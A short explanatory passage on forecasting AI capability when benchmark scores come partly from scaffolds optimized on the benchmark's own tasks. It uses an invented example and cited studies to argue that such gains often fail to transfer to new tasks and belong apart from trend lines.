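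A forecaster predicting the next leaderboard record can count gains on searched tasks, because the record will probably include them too. For a capability forecast, it is sensible to calculate the result twice, once without the gain and once with all of it. If model D's 12 points in the invented example came only from searched tasks, its score on new ones might be anywhere between 60% and 72%. With steady progress of 10 points, the fifth model would score between 70% and 82%. If a decision depends on where in that range the model falls, the forecaster needs results on new tasks.

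A standard discount can't replace tests on new tasks, because the share of the gain that carries over varies too much. On new tasks from the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues' shared search kept none of its gain, and Lehmann and Vahdati's revisions kept a third. In Xia and colleagues' test on legal work, Meta-Harness kept almost two-thirds. Until someone tests an optimized scaffold on new tasks, forecasters should label its score separately on the chart and leave it out of the trend line.
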